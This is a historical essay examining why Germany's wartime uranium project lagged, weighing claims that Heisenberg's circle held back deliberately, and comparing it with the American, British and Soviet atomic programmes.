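The cost is the easiest part of the plan to defend. Hanford cost about 390 million dollars to the end of 1945 and Los Alamos about 74 million. Together that is 1.2 billion marks at 2.5 marks to the dollar, which would have made the plutonium programme cheaper than the V-2, or 2.3 billion at 5 marks to the dollar, which would have made it slightly more expensive. Popp and colleagues appear to mix the two rates. They put Hanford at half the cost of the V-2, which is correct at 2.5 marks to the dollar, and Oak Ridge at three times the cost of the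 V-2, which is correct only at 5.

A German programme could have been smaller than Hanford, which had 750 megawatts of piles, but not as cheap as Popp and de Klerk once suggested. They divided the cost of the American plants by the number of bombs those plants could make in a year and got about 100 million marks for each of the first bombs. But Germany would have had to pay for an entire pile, extraction plant and bomb laboratory before it had a single bomb.

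Popp and colleagues take the 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers of the V-2 programme as an upper limit for labour. The number is plausible, since 45,000 people lived in the Hanford construction camp in July 1944. They expect that Germany would have made prisoners build and run the radioactive plants without protection. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, feared the same. But the rocket programme turned to concentration-camp prisoners only in 1943, when the pile would already have had to be running. Prisoners also could not have replaced the specialists. They assembled a missile that engineers had spent years designing, whereas a plutonium programme in 1940 would have had to begin with the chemistry of an element that nobody in Germany could make.

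The cavern is a reasonable but partial answer to bombing. Neufeld notes that the underground V-2 factory was hard for the Allies to hit. But heavy-water plants needed large amounts of electricity, and Popp and colleagues accept that plants built at German power stations would have been vulnerable. The Allies went to great lengths to attack a heavy-water supply that fed only laboratory experiments, so they would hardly have ignored a larger one.

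The weakest assumption in the four-year timetable is that there would be no serious delays. Fission produces xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly, and when the first Hanford pile started up, xenon stopped the reaction within days. The engineers solved the problem by loading more uranium, but the pile did not reach full power until February 1945, more than four months later. A German team with barely enough uranium for a pile would have had none to add. Plutonium also tends to explode too early, which forced Los Alamos to invent a way of crushing it inwards with explosives timed to about a millionth of a second. German experts on shaped charges might have done this faster, which Popp and colleagues count as a possible German advantage. But German weapons projects could also run late. In September 1939 Dornberger promised to have the V-2 ready in two years, and it took five.

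A plutonium programme would also have been unlikely to win approval in the summer of 1940. In November 1939 Hitler had cut the steel for the rocket centre at Peenemünde from 6,000 to 2,000 tonnes a month, and in 1940 the missile's future came into doubt three times. By then the rocket engineers had a large research centre, the confidence of the general staff and eight years of completed work. The physicists would have had to ask for a similar sum based on a short paper in an American journal.

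## Did the scientists hold back on purpose?

The physicists never asked for as much money as the rocket engineers did. Heisenberg later admitted that he had deliberately asked Speer for very little, and some of his colleagues said they had not wanted Hitler to have a bomb. If they slowed the work on purpose, the rivalry between the pile groups and the lack of heavy water were partly results of that choice. The project would then be weak evidence about why a team that wants to succeed falls behind.

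### The positions since 1947

The first explanation was unflattering to the German scientists. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the Alsos mission, questioned them, searched their laboratories and helped collect some 400 secret reports. He concluded in *Alsos* (1947) that Germany had no meaningful nuclear weapons programme. According to Wellerstein's *When bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), Goudsmit took the light secrecy around the work as a sign that it had not gone far. Reed traces the low postwar opinion of Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker to Goudsmit's book. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose returned to this explanation in 1998, arguing that Heisenberg had misunderstood the bomb and that his loyalty to Germany had compromised him.

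The journalist Robert Jungk gave the opposite account in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (published in German in 1956). According to Gottstein, Jungk said that Heisenberg could have built a bomb but secretly planned to keep it from Hitler for moral reasons. Thomas Powers, also a journalist, made a similar case in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). HistoryNet quotes him as saying that Heisenberg "killed" the project.

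Powers's suggestion that a serious effort begun in mid-1940 might have led to a test in 1943 is not credible. At the highest power that any pile had reached by mid-1943, making the plutonium for one bomb would have taken more than 150 years. Powers also compared Heisenberg's lack of zeal to a poison that leaves no trace. The main difficulty with his theory is this lack of evidence.

The American historian Mark Walker studied the secret reports after their release and has defended a middle position in books of 1989, 1995 and 2024. He argues that the Nazi state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required, but that the scientists worked as hard as their materials allowed. In an article for PBS, however, he wrote that most of the scientists neither slowed their research nor pushed as hard as they could have to make bombs. The two statements are compatible only if the scientists worked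 hard on piles and isotope separation, and not on weapons.

In 2023, Popp and de Klerk revived a less heroic version of the idea that the scientists held back. They argue that the scientists and the army office both avoided any success visible enough to make politicians demand a bomb, mainly because they thought trying to build one would be futile and, for the scientists, dangerous. On the account of Gottstein, who worked at Heisenberg's institute from 1950 to 1970, the physicists found that a bomb would take too long, officials agreed, and Heisenberg was relieved that nobody forced him to choose. Gottstein sees no sabotage, scruples or incompetence.

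Nearly every direct statement about motive dates from after the war, when the speakers had reputations to repair. *An Explosive of Quite Unimaginable Force* (Noll, 2013), a student paper largely sympathetic to Heisenberg, lists reasons he might have adjusted his story. He may have been ashamed of his role or too proud to admit failure, and he wanted to continue nuclear research under Allied occupation.

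Sources disagree even about what Heisenberg claimed. HistoryNet reports that he said the physicists deliberately misled the government because the idea of a bomb in Hitler's hands was horrible. According to Wellerstein, Heisenberg was always vague and only hinted that the physicists might not have wanted a bomb.

Wartime papers are unlikely to record that a scientist was holding back on purpose, because nobody could safely write that under the Nazis. Much of the evidence is also work that was not done. If a physicist's files contain no calculation of a critical mass, he may have refused to do one, not cared about it, or not known how. Evidence is useful if it fits one of these explanations better than the others.

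### The visit to Bohr

In September 1941 Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker went to occupied Copenhagen for a conference at the German Culture Institute, which the German Foreign Ministry had set up for propaganda. Heisenberg used the trip to see Niels Bohr, his mentor from the 1920s, who was boycotting the institute. Both men later said that Heisenberg began to hint at atomic bombs during one of their talks and that Bohr cut the conversation short, but they agreed on little else.

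Heisenberg told Gottstein his version in 1969. He said he had wanted to ask whether the world's few nuclear physicists could agree not to build atomic weapons. He had spoken in hints, because telling a foreigner about the German project could count as treason, and never got to his question.

Bohr remembered Heisenberg's visit differently. In drafts that Physics World summarises, he wrote that Heisenberg thought Germany was bound to win and urged the Danes to cooperate. In another draft, which Gottstein quotes, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg told him he had spent two years working exclusively on the question of atomic weapons. Bohr took this to mean that Germany was building bombs under Heisenberg's leadership.

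Bohr began these drafts, letters of protest that he never posted, after reading Jungk's book in Danish. Jungk had described the conversation as if Heisenberg had actually asked his question. Bohr, who had heard no such thing, assumed that Heisenberg was the source of the story and had approved it. The Niels Bohr Archive dates the earliest draft, which was inside Bohr's copy of the book, to late 1957 or early 1958.

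Historians expected a great deal from this letter once they knew it existed. Bohr's family released all eleven documents about the meeting on 6 February 2002 to prevent misunderstandings about their contents, according to the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* (2002). Most are unsent drafts from 1957 or later, as Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002) explains. Some are only birthday greetings and thanks from 1961.

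The archive's director, Finn Aaserud, warned that Bohr had written them all at least sixteen years after the event. The historian Gerald Holton points out that Bohr repeated his account many times, adding details without contradicting himself. This shows that Bohr was sure of his memory, though he could still have been wrong.

Jungk made Heisenberg sound more certain than he was. In a letter to Jungk, excerpted in the American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, Heisenberg called his own account "in a sense an after the fact analysis" and doubted that every point was accurate. Jungk printed only part of the letter, and Gottstein adds that he kept the praise and left out the criticism, including Heisenberg's remark that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler. Noll writes that Heisenberg never tried to correct Jungk's story of a conspiracy, but the letters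 Gottstein cites show that he objected to some of it, at least in private.

A letter from 1941 is closer to the event. Before leaving Copenhagen, Heisenberg wrote to his wife about a pleasant evening at Bohr's house two days after the failed conversation. They had talked about physics, Heisenberg had played the piano, and Bohr had read aloud. Bohr's anger therefore either came later or was milder than the legend suggests.

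The second letter, which Heisenberg wrote to a friend on 1 October, bears more directly on intent. In it he called the idea of using atomic energy for large-scale destruction "imagination run wild", though he did not rule it out for the distant future. After the war he said that from September 1941 the physicists had seen an open road to the bomb. He may have meant that a bomb was possible in principle but many years away. But if he really considered it a fantasy for the time being, there was little for him to hold back.

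Even if Heisenberg remembered Copenhagen perfectly, his hope of proposing a future agreement among physicists is no evidence that he was already slowing the German work. Bohr's version counts somewhat against restraint, since Heisenberg had no obvious reason to say he had devoted two years to the bomb if he was avoiding work on it. Gottstein answers that Bohr had looked doubtful and that Heisenberg was trying to convince him such weapons were possible.

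Reed adds that the message Heisenberg claimed he had meant to send would probably have backfired. If a German had assured the Allies that nobody was building a bomb, they would have taken it for disinformation and worked harder.

### What they said at Farm Hall

The prisoners discussed their motives within hours of hearing about Hiroshima, in a conversation Walker follows through the British transcripts. Wirtz said he was glad that they had not had the bomb. Von Weizsäcker went much further, saying that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle" and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win.

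Hahn replied at once that he did not believe von Weizsäcker's claim, although he was thankful that the project had failed. Bagge told Diebner that the claim was absurd, and that it might be true of von Weizsäcker himself "but not for all of us". These objections are more credible than the claim because they came from colleagues who knew the project and would have gained from agreeing.

Heisenberg said that "at the bottom of my heart I was really glad" to have worked on a uranium machine instead of a bomb. There is no reason to doubt him, but he could be glad the question never came up without having decided it. He reportedly told his wife much the same in 1942, that luckily circumstances had kept them from having to make a real decision.

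Gerlach took the news hardest. He went to his room and wept, and a British officer compared him to a defeated general. Heisenberg told Hahn that Gerlach was the only one of them who had really wanted a German victory. If Heisenberg was right, Gerlach, who ran the project for its last sixteen months, did not want to hold it back.

The next day the physicist Max von Laue wrote to his son in America with an explanation that combined practical and moral reasons. He wrote that Germany would never have supplied the money or the people, that nobody had expected a bomb in the near future, and that none of the scientists had wanted to put one in Hitler's hands. Laue had not worked on uranium, so he was partly repeating what he had heard in the house.

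The claim that the scientists had held back on purpose disappeared again from the statement all ten men signed a little later. Heisenberg and Gerlach wrote in it that by the end of 1941 the research had shown that nuclear energy could drive machines, but that Germany did not seem to have the technical means to make a bomb. Bagge noted in his diary that the story had considerable but not complete support.

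As prisoners of the Allies, the scientists would have found it very useful to put a shared refusal on principle on record. Popp and de Klerk attribute its omission to fear of public opinion in Germany. Gerlach had warned the others that Germans would regard them as saboteurs and that they would not stay alive for long. The fear was probably real, but it would have given the scientists the same reason for silence whether or not they had held back.

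The transcripts are also the main evidence for incompetence. HistoryNet argues that Heisenberg could not understand what a bomb required, because he bungled his estimate of the critical mass. But his correct lecture eight days later suggests that he could do the calculation but had not done it earlier.

According to Gottstein, Hans Bethe thought that perhaps Heisenberg had not wanted to know. Popp and de Klerk like the suggestion by Michael Frayn, who wrote the play *Copenhagen*, that if Heisenberg had withheld the fatal knowledge, "it was from himself". Historians can hardly test this idea, because no document could show that a man had not hidden something from himself.

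### What Heisenberg declined to do

The best single piece of evidence for restraint is Heisenberg's refusal of Speer's offer to build cyclotrons. German nuclear physicists badly wanted particle accelerators, so a physicist who cared only about research should have accepted. Popp and de Klerk call the lack of accelerators a sacrifice that made German physics less competitive.

The offer may have been worth less than it sounded. Physicists in Vienna ordered a neutron generator early in 1941, and the manufacturer quoted a delivery time of 36 months. In June 1942, the month of Speer's meeting, a higher priority rating cut this to 22 months, but the machine never arrived. Heisenberg knew how slowly such projects moved in Germany, though he could not have foreseen everything that happened with this order.

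Above all, a large gift from the armaments minister would have created expectations. Heisenberg's refusal is good evidence that he wanted the project to stay small, but it doesn't show why. He told Ermenc that the physicists had to avoid a commitment to a big bomb effort, which fits conscience and self-protection equally well.

Heisenberg's resistance to Harteck's dry-ice experiment in 1940 is harder to read as restraint. Popp and de Klerk infer from his later admission that he knew what Harteck needed and feared that an early success would set off a bomb programme. But the experiment came before von Weizsäcker's suggestion that a pile could produce an explosive, so a chain reaction would have brought Germany no closer to any bomb Heisenberg then knew how to make, though it might still have excited politicians. His stated objections sound more like those of a fastidious theorist and a rival.

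Heisenberg also told Ermenc that he, von Weizsäcker and Wirtz had thought it very important that "these things must remain in our hands". Popp and de Klerk take this as a sign of the three men's strategy. It does show that they wanted control, but people usually want control of a project so they can run it their way, and Heisenberg's aims included a working pile.

### Time for other physics

Heisenberg spent much of the war on subjects unrelated to uranium. He published three long papers on the theory of elementary particles in 1943 and 1944. He also organised a colloquium on cosmic rays and edited the lectures as a book, with contributions from von Weizsäcker and Wirtz.

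Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation published in German journals during the war, many by members of the Uranium Club. But in the United States, physicists who could have worked on a bomb had stopped publishing.

Rudolf Peierls studied the German journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from the cosmic-ray book. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, examined a German paper on the half-life of uranium-238. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception.

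The publications are strong evidence that the project did not fully occupy its members, but they do not show that anyone was avoiding it, because theorists had little to do while the pile lacked heavy water.

The Vienna group's example suggests that many of the less prominent members simply carried on with their normal work. The group's staff hardly changed, apart from one new recruit and the Jewish colleagues whom the Nazis had expelled. They used the same amplifiers to count nuclear fragments and the same kind of neutron source as before the war. Willibald Jentschke finished a secret report in March 1941, published it almost unchanged the next year, and used his research for the project to qualify as a professor in 1943.

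According to Popp and de Klerk, Jentschke later recalled that the group could choose its own topics as long as it measured nuclear data. The project funded the careers of men like him and kept them away from the front. The question of whether to build a bomb did not come up in their laboratory, so they had no occasion to refuse. Their experience explains less about Heisenberg and Diebner, who met the officials and decided how to use the uranium.

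### Steps towards a weapon

Any theory that the scientists held back on purpose also has to explain why they volunteered information about weapons. Von Weizsäcker, who said in 1945 that the physicists had held back on principle, told the army in 1940 that a pile could produce an explosive. In 1941 he drafted a patent application that covered a bomb.

He might have changed his mind afterwards. According to Noll, he and Heisenberg dated their first discussions of the ethics of the work to around September 1941. But five months later Heisenberg described element 94 to senior officials, few of whom could have learned of it any other way at the time. Josef Schintlmeister of the Vienna group, who believed he had found the element in ore, wrote for the same conference that he did not need to spell out what several kilograms of it would mean. He had estimated a yield of about a tenth of a gram per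 ton of smelting residue. None of these men was hiding the possibility of a weapon from the state.

In *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), the historian Rainer Karlsch used newly available documents from Moscow to argue that German scientists had tested nuclear devices in the last months of the war. Walker accepts part of this claim. In his article for PBS, he wrote that a small group under Diebner, with Gerlach's strong support, tested a hollow shell of high explosive meant to set off fission and fusion, but that nobody knows its exact form or whether it produced any nuclear reaction.

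Most specialists reject the claim that a nuclear explosion took place. Popp and colleagues dismiss both Karlsch's bombs and Schumann's fusion bomb as impossible. Wellerstein credits Karlsch with serious research but finds the evidence far too thin. He also examined a diagram that Karlsch and Walker published in 2005 as a Nazi bomb design. Its label uses "plutonium", the American name for element 94, so it must date from after the war. Wellerstein thinks the person who drew it probably copied it from a 1946 Austrian book.

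Wellerstein argues more generally that big programmes leave big traces, and neither the Alsos mission nor the Farm Hall recordings revealed any. That rules out a large secret programme, but a single small test would have left fewer traces. If Diebner's group did test a small device, its members were not holding back in 1945, though they were still very far from an atomic bomb.

### From delay to strategy

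Popp and de Klerk rely on a pattern more than on any single act. They list twelve peculiarities of the project, including the missing cyclotrons, the unused Belgian uranium, the neglect of element 94, the choice of heavy water and the failure to combine the groups' materials. They argue that mismanagement, mistakes and wartime shortages explain some of the twelve, but that all twelve caused delay. They consider this too consistent to be a coincidence and conclude that "there must have been a strategy."

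Anyone who looks for oddities in a project that achieved little will end up with a list of delays. That list leaves out what sped the work up, such as Harteck's better process for making heavy water, Bothe's call for a carbon pile, and the effort to build one more pile at Haigerloch as the country collapsed.

Delays in different parts of a project can also coincide without anyone planning them. If a project has low priority, every part of it waits for the same scarce materials and the same indifferent officials. The army's lack of interest in the uranium project is well documented, and a common cause like this would be expected to slow every part of the work.

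Some of the twelve peculiarities also seem less strange now. Popp and de Klerk have since accepted that heavy water was the correct choice, and pooling the groups' materials would still not have produced a chain reaction.

Popp and de Klerk themselves say that the scientists did not collude, and that mistrust and secrecy kept them from discussing where the project was going. That means only Heisenberg's small circle could have carried out a strategy of delay. But Wirtz, who belonged to that circle, seems to have known of no such plan. After the war he blamed weak leadership and the rivalry between Heisenberg and Diebner.

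The army is even less likely to have joined in holding back. Officials who wanted to keep Nazi leaders from thinking about a bomb would hardly have praised element 94 in their February 1942 report or helped to organize lectures to which Himmler was invited.

Heisenberg did, however, want a small project under physicists' control, and by 1942 he was acting to keep it small. That helps explain why nobody proposed a bomb programme. It does not explain why the project never achieved a chain reaction, because he wanted a pile and was still trying to build one in April 1945.

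A lost letter could strengthen the case that the scientists held back on purpose. Paul Rosbaud, who edited a leading German science journal during the war, told the Alsos mission in 1945 that Heisenberg had belonged to a group with a private understanding. He said its members had written to a few colleagues abroad at the start of the war to say they would restrict themselves to basic research. One recipient was W. G. Burgers, a professor in Delft, but the letter is not among his surviving papers.

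Rosbaud had a low opinion of the physicists' scruples in general. According to Noll, when some of them expressed relief in mid-1942 that the government had given up hope of a bomb in time for the war, Rosbaud told them that if they knew how to build one, "you'd present it to your Fuhrer on a silver platter".

In their 2026 article with Reed, Popp and de Klerk no longer argue that the physicists had a strategy. They ask whether physicists in Germany avoided the subject of the bomb to keep their distance from a brutal regime, and answer, "We will never know." They also find the army's lack of interest in a bomb reasonable. If they are right, an honest assessment would have led to much the same small project, whether or not anyone was holding back.

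## What did the American programme have besides first-rate scientists?

Until late 1941 the American uranium project was small and slow too. After Fermi's talk to naval officers in March 1939, the navy gave Columbia University 1,500 dollars towards his work on graphite. That October the economist Alexander Sachs took President Franklin Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein, who thought uranium might yield extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was supporting research on it. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and the army and navy gave it 6,000 dollars. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, about 3,200 dollars of this had been spent on graphite and cadmium by November 1940.

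A year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about 300,000 dollars, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. Germany may have been spending more on uranium than the United States. If it spread its 10 million marks evenly over the war, it had spent about 4 million by then, or between 0.8 and 1.6 million dollars.

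Ord (2022) compares the five wartime programmes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* and puts American spending at 15 million dollars up to September 1942 and 1.8 billion over the next three years. Fermi, Szilard, Compton and many others worked on the project in both periods, so their talent cannot explain the increase.

This before-and-after comparison has two weaknesses. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in between, although the American government had decided to enlarge the project shortly before the attack. The physics had also improved, since the Berkeley group had shown by May 1941 that plutonium would split, but German physicists could have inferred the value of plutonium from 1940 onwards.

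### How the estimates reached the president

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, improved the project's position in government well before its budget grew. In June 1940 he persuaded Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body for weapons research, and became its head. The new committee reported directly to the president and took over Briggs's committee.

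At first this made little difference. That April, Briggs's committee had put off any recommendation until Fermi could measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and a year later physicists were complaining to Bush about the pace. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, which Briggs also wanted, according to the Smyth Report. In May 1941 Compton's panel reported that fission was unlikely to matter in the war within two years, and proposed spending $350,000, mostly on piles. Bush asked for a second report with more attention to engineering and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, was disappointed when the panel's July report barely covered it.

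Within days he had a draft of the British study. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now considered a bomb practicable. It estimated that 25 pounds (about 11 kg) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. For comparison, it quoted an account of the 1917 munitions ship explosion at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. It put the cost of a plant making three bombs a month at about 5 million pounds, and the chemical company ICI thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, but still asked for the work to be given the highest priority.

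Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, often gets the credit for what happened next. Briggs had filed the British findings away without showing them to his committee. Oliphant flew to the United States in the summer of 1941 to find out why nobody had responded, and took the findings to Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron. Ord tells the story this way, and so does *Industrializing a small field*, an essay that presents Bush as a model for AI safety researchers.

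Both accounts leave out that Bush already had the draft. He and his deputy James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, had received it in July through their own liaison office in London. Oliphant's visit had more effect on the physicists. In September Lawrence and Compton discussed the work with Conant in Chicago and agreed that the government should push it harder. Without Oliphant's visit, Bush might well still have gone to the president, but perhaps later and with fewer leading physicists behind him.

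Bush met Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible and find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without asking again. Roosevelt also said he could find the money. The same day, Bush asked Compton for a third report.

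### Estimates good enough to act on

The National Academy of Sciences (1941) delivered its report on 6 November. The panel expected a useful number of bombs in three to four years if the country spent "all possible effort" on the programme. The United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months later.

Compton's panel had not seen the MAUD report, and the Smyth Report treats the two studies as independent. They overlapped a little, because the Academy's appendix on the efficiency of the explosion uses results from a secret British manuscript. But the Americans made their own, gloomier estimates, expecting a kilogram of uranium-235 to do about a fifth of the damage the British predicted and the plant to cost several times as much. In his covering letter to Roosevelt, published by the National Security Archive, Bush suggested that the caution might come from the "hard-headed engineers"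 on the panel.

The German army summarised its own work three months later. The table compares what officials in each country could read.

| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Academy, November 1941 | German army, February 1942 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 needed | About 11 kg for a bomb | 2 to 100 kg | 10 to 100 kg | 46 kg is the critical mass of a bare sphere |
| Cost | £5 million for the plant, about $20 million | $80 million to $130 million in all | Not assessed | About $1.2 billion for Oak Ridge alone |
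| Date of first bombs | End of 1943 | Late 1944 to late 1945 | Not assessed | July and August 1945 |

The German estimate of the critical mass, the physical quantity historians argue about most, was as good as the American one. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* adds that the MAUD Committee gave a pessimistic estimate of 43 kg, close to the true value. The upper limit of the Academy's range was fifty times the lower, but the panel did not consider this a major problem because a larger bomb would also do more damage.

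The German officials lacked a cost, a date and a list of next steps. The Academy's panel recommended building trial separators, obtaining a sample of uranium-235 to measure, starting engineering plans at once and putting a development engineer in charge of separation. It thought some millions of dollars would be enough to begin.

The American programme underestimated its total cost by a factor of about ten, and the British estimate was worse. These errors may have helped the programme. Nobody knows whether Roosevelt would have encouraged Bush in October 1941 if he had expected a bill of 2 billion dollars. By the time the true scale became clear, the government had committed to much of the work.

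### Paying before the proof

Historians date the American decision differently. Reed notes that the official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission place it at the meeting of 9 October. He also warns against reading too much into Roosevelt's famous note returning the Academy's report, "V. B. OK", because it was not an official go-ahead. Atomic Archive concludes that no single decision created the project. That fits the record best, since Roosevelt and Bush enlarged it in steps:

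- On 6 December 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, Conant announced an "all out" effort. Bush set up a board of engineers to plan the plants and divided the research among Compton, Lawrence and the chemist Harold Urey.
- On 18 December Lawrence received 400,000 dollars for separating isotopes with magnets, more than the government had approved for all uranium research before the attack.
- In March 1942 Roosevelt told Bush to push the whole project because time was "very much of the essence".
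- In May Conant counted five production methods that seemed about equally likely to work. Taking them all to production would cost 500 million dollars, but he feared that dropping any one might cause a serious delay.
- In June Roosevelt approved a plan for full-scale plants and brought in the army to build them.
- In December, two weeks after Fermi's first chain reaction, Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked for at least 315 million dollars more. Roosevelt approved the expansion on 28 December.

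When Roosevelt approved the plants in June 1942, nobody had built a self-sustaining pile or proved a way to enrich uranium by the kilogram. Workers broke ground for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge in February 1943, still six months before its first experimental unit ran.

The German army faced the same uncertainty and made the opposite decision. On 5 December 1941, the day before Conant's announcement, Schumann sent his letter demanding certainty that the work would have an application.

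Compton and Groves then used the money effectively. Compton had little reason to expect the plutonium work, because the Academy's third report had left plutonium out, and the Smyth Report says that Bush authorised him to explore it "as an afterthought". Two weeks later he had drawn up his timetable, with dates, for producing it. In January 1942 he decided to bring the pile work together in Chicago, and that spring Fermi's group came from New York with its materials and another group came from Princeton. No one in Germany ever merged the pile groups like this.

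The army's first commander for the project, Colonel James Marshall, moved too slowly for his superiors, and on 17 September 1942 they replaced him with Groves. Groves had been overseeing all the army's construction in the United States, including the Pentagon. He knew which companies could build and run large plants, and how to get what he wanted from officials in Washington. Within days of his appointment he was securing uranium ore, buying land and approaching contractors. The plan of June 1942 had advised starting with the work that interfered least with the rest of the war effort. In September the project got a priority rating of AA-1, which gave it a much stronger claim on scarce materials.

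The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford. Popp and colleagues report that it interviewed more than 262,000 applicants and hired over 94,000 to keep an average of 22,500 people at work. Germany's largest pile group could not have organised anything like this, and nobody asked a German company to do it.

### Testing the conditions against Germany

This history suggests eight conditions that may have mattered. The table also includes the early American project, because a condition it already met cannot by itself explain why the work later sped up.

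| Condition | United States to mid-1941 | United States from 1942 | Germany | Britain in 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feasibility argument for officials | No | Yes | An estimate of critical mass, without cost or date | Yes |
| A sponsor able to commit the state | Roosevelt, little involved | Roosevelt, through Bush | None before Speer in 1942 | Churchill |
| Commitment before proof | No | Yes | No | Yes, for research |
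| One authority over scarce materials | Briggs, with little to distribute | Compton for piles, then Groves | No | Little to distribute |
| Industrial contractors | Few | Yes | A few suppliers | ICI |
| Several funded routes | In laboratories | Up to production | In laboratories | Mainly one |
| Safety from bombing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fear of a rival | Mostly among refugee physicists | Yes | Little | Yes |

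The United States had always been safe from bombing, so that safety did not start the American acceleration. Bombing also does not explain the German decisions of 1940 to 1942, because it did not drive the project out of Berlin until 1943. It would have mattered a great deal if Germany had tried to build large plants.

Fear of a German bomb had more effect on American officials once they believed that a bomb could be ready during the war. Einstein warned Roosevelt about Germany in a 1939 letter, and the result was a committee with 6,000 dollars. In June 1942 Bush and Conant argued that if able scientists thought four methods would work, an enemy with enough time could succeed too. German officials had heard from Heisenberg that the Americans were working hard on the problem, but nobody had given them reason to think that the work could succeed in time to affect the war.

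Someone also had to press the case for feasibility. Briggs reported to one of Roosevelt's aides, so the project had access to the White House from the start, but he did not act on the British findings. Bush had access, money and a strong wish to get an answer. Germany had no such person. Diebner was too junior, his superiors did not press for an answer, and Heisenberg asked Speer for very little.

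The German army office that refused to pay for the uranium project before seeing proof did pay early for the V-2 factory, so the refusal was a choice about this project. The army probably had more confidence in the rocket engineers, who had spent years winning it over, while no physicist had done the same for uranium.

The remaining conditions depended largely on the first three. A project with 300,000 dollars cannot take five methods to production or make full use of DuPont. Briggs's committee was already a single authority, but that achieved little while it had so few resources to distribute. Gerlach would have had the same problem in 1944, since even a merged pile group would have been short of heavy water.

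Before deciding whether to build a factory, the British and American governments had advice from engineers and managers who knew how to plan one. ICI supplied the date in the MAUD report, and managers from Bell Laboratories and Westinghouse sat on the Academy's panel. The German project had no graduate engineers, and the physicists who advised Speer could not have told him with any authority how long a plutonium plant would take.

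Running several methods at once was expensive, but it protected the Americans from mistakes. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge started late, and plutonium turned out to be so prone to exploding early that Ord thinks the Americans might have abandoned it if they had known sooner. The German pile builders had no alternative when the Allies cut off their heavy water.

### The race against Germany

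The Americans and British were afraid of a German bomb programme that did not exist. They had some true information. Briggs's committee heard in April 1940 that a large part of a Kaiser Wilhelm institute in Berlin was now working on uranium. The MAUD Committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, and reasoned that its own approach to the bomb would occur to "any capable physicist". By May 1942 American planners thought the Germans might be some distance ahead.

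The Americans assumed that German physicists had worked out how to make a bomb and had convinced their government. The physicists had done neither, although they were capable enough.

German journals gave a more accurate picture. Popp and colleagues have found a report, probably from late 1941, in which Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist in Britain, examined a paper by Houtermans on the energy needed to separate isotopes. Fuchs found no attempt to apply the calculation to a large plant and thought the paper had little practical value, though he acknowledged that it might be a decoy. In August 1942, the month the US Army formally established the Manhattan District, he and Peierls went through about six months of German publications and found mostly matters of minor importance. Peierls later called his findings from these surveys reassuring.

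The Americans probably never made a systematic study of this kind. In March 1944 Oppenheimer examined a German paper that had begun as a secret report in January 1942 and appeared unchanged in a journal two years later. In a letter to the security officer Robert Furman, he left open whether the ignorance the paper suggested was real or "feigned".

Published papers could not have shown whether Germany had a bomb programme, because a government hiding one might keep its physicists publishing as a cover. Spies might have learned more, and Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the German project when they put so much effort into sabotaging its heavy water. The Allies feared a German bomb until the Alsos mission captured von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. By then the Manhattan Project was too large and too far advanced for the news to stop it.

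Given what they knew, the Allies had good reason to act on their fear of a German bomb. They risked wasting money if they were wrong, but they could lose the war if they ignored a real threat. The fear was mistaken, but it sped up the programme as much as a real rival would have, because officials believed that one was close.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain understood the bomb before anyone else and acted sooner. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) dates Churchill's approval of a bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, to 30 August 1941, almost six weeks before Bush's meeting with Roosevelt. Britain also had ICI and an urgent fear of Germany. But Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US government's official history, explains that Britain lacked the resources for a full bomb programme while it was fighting for survival.

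Britain's MAUD Committee warned early on that a plant to separate uranium-235 would need the same highly skilled workers as turbine manufacture, and that scientists were becoming hard to find. To save manpower, the British concentrated on uranium-235 and did not pursue plutonium, although in December 1940 a British physicist had recommended studying it. They soon saw North America as a better place for the work because it was far from the fighting and close to Canadian uranium. They eventually accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site.

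Britain had the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, a willing prime minister and a major chemical company, and still could not build the plants during the war. This is strong evidence that a German version of the memorandum would not have been enough. Britain also had a rich ally to take over the work, while Germany would have had to build everything within range of Allied bombers.

The Soviet Union had capable physicists and a uranium programme from 1939, but cut it back when Germany invaded in 1941. Ord puts the revived project of 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, even smaller than Germany's. Soviet physicists had also made a serious mistake. They had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and so believed that a pile would need enriched uranium. They corrected this only after spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium.

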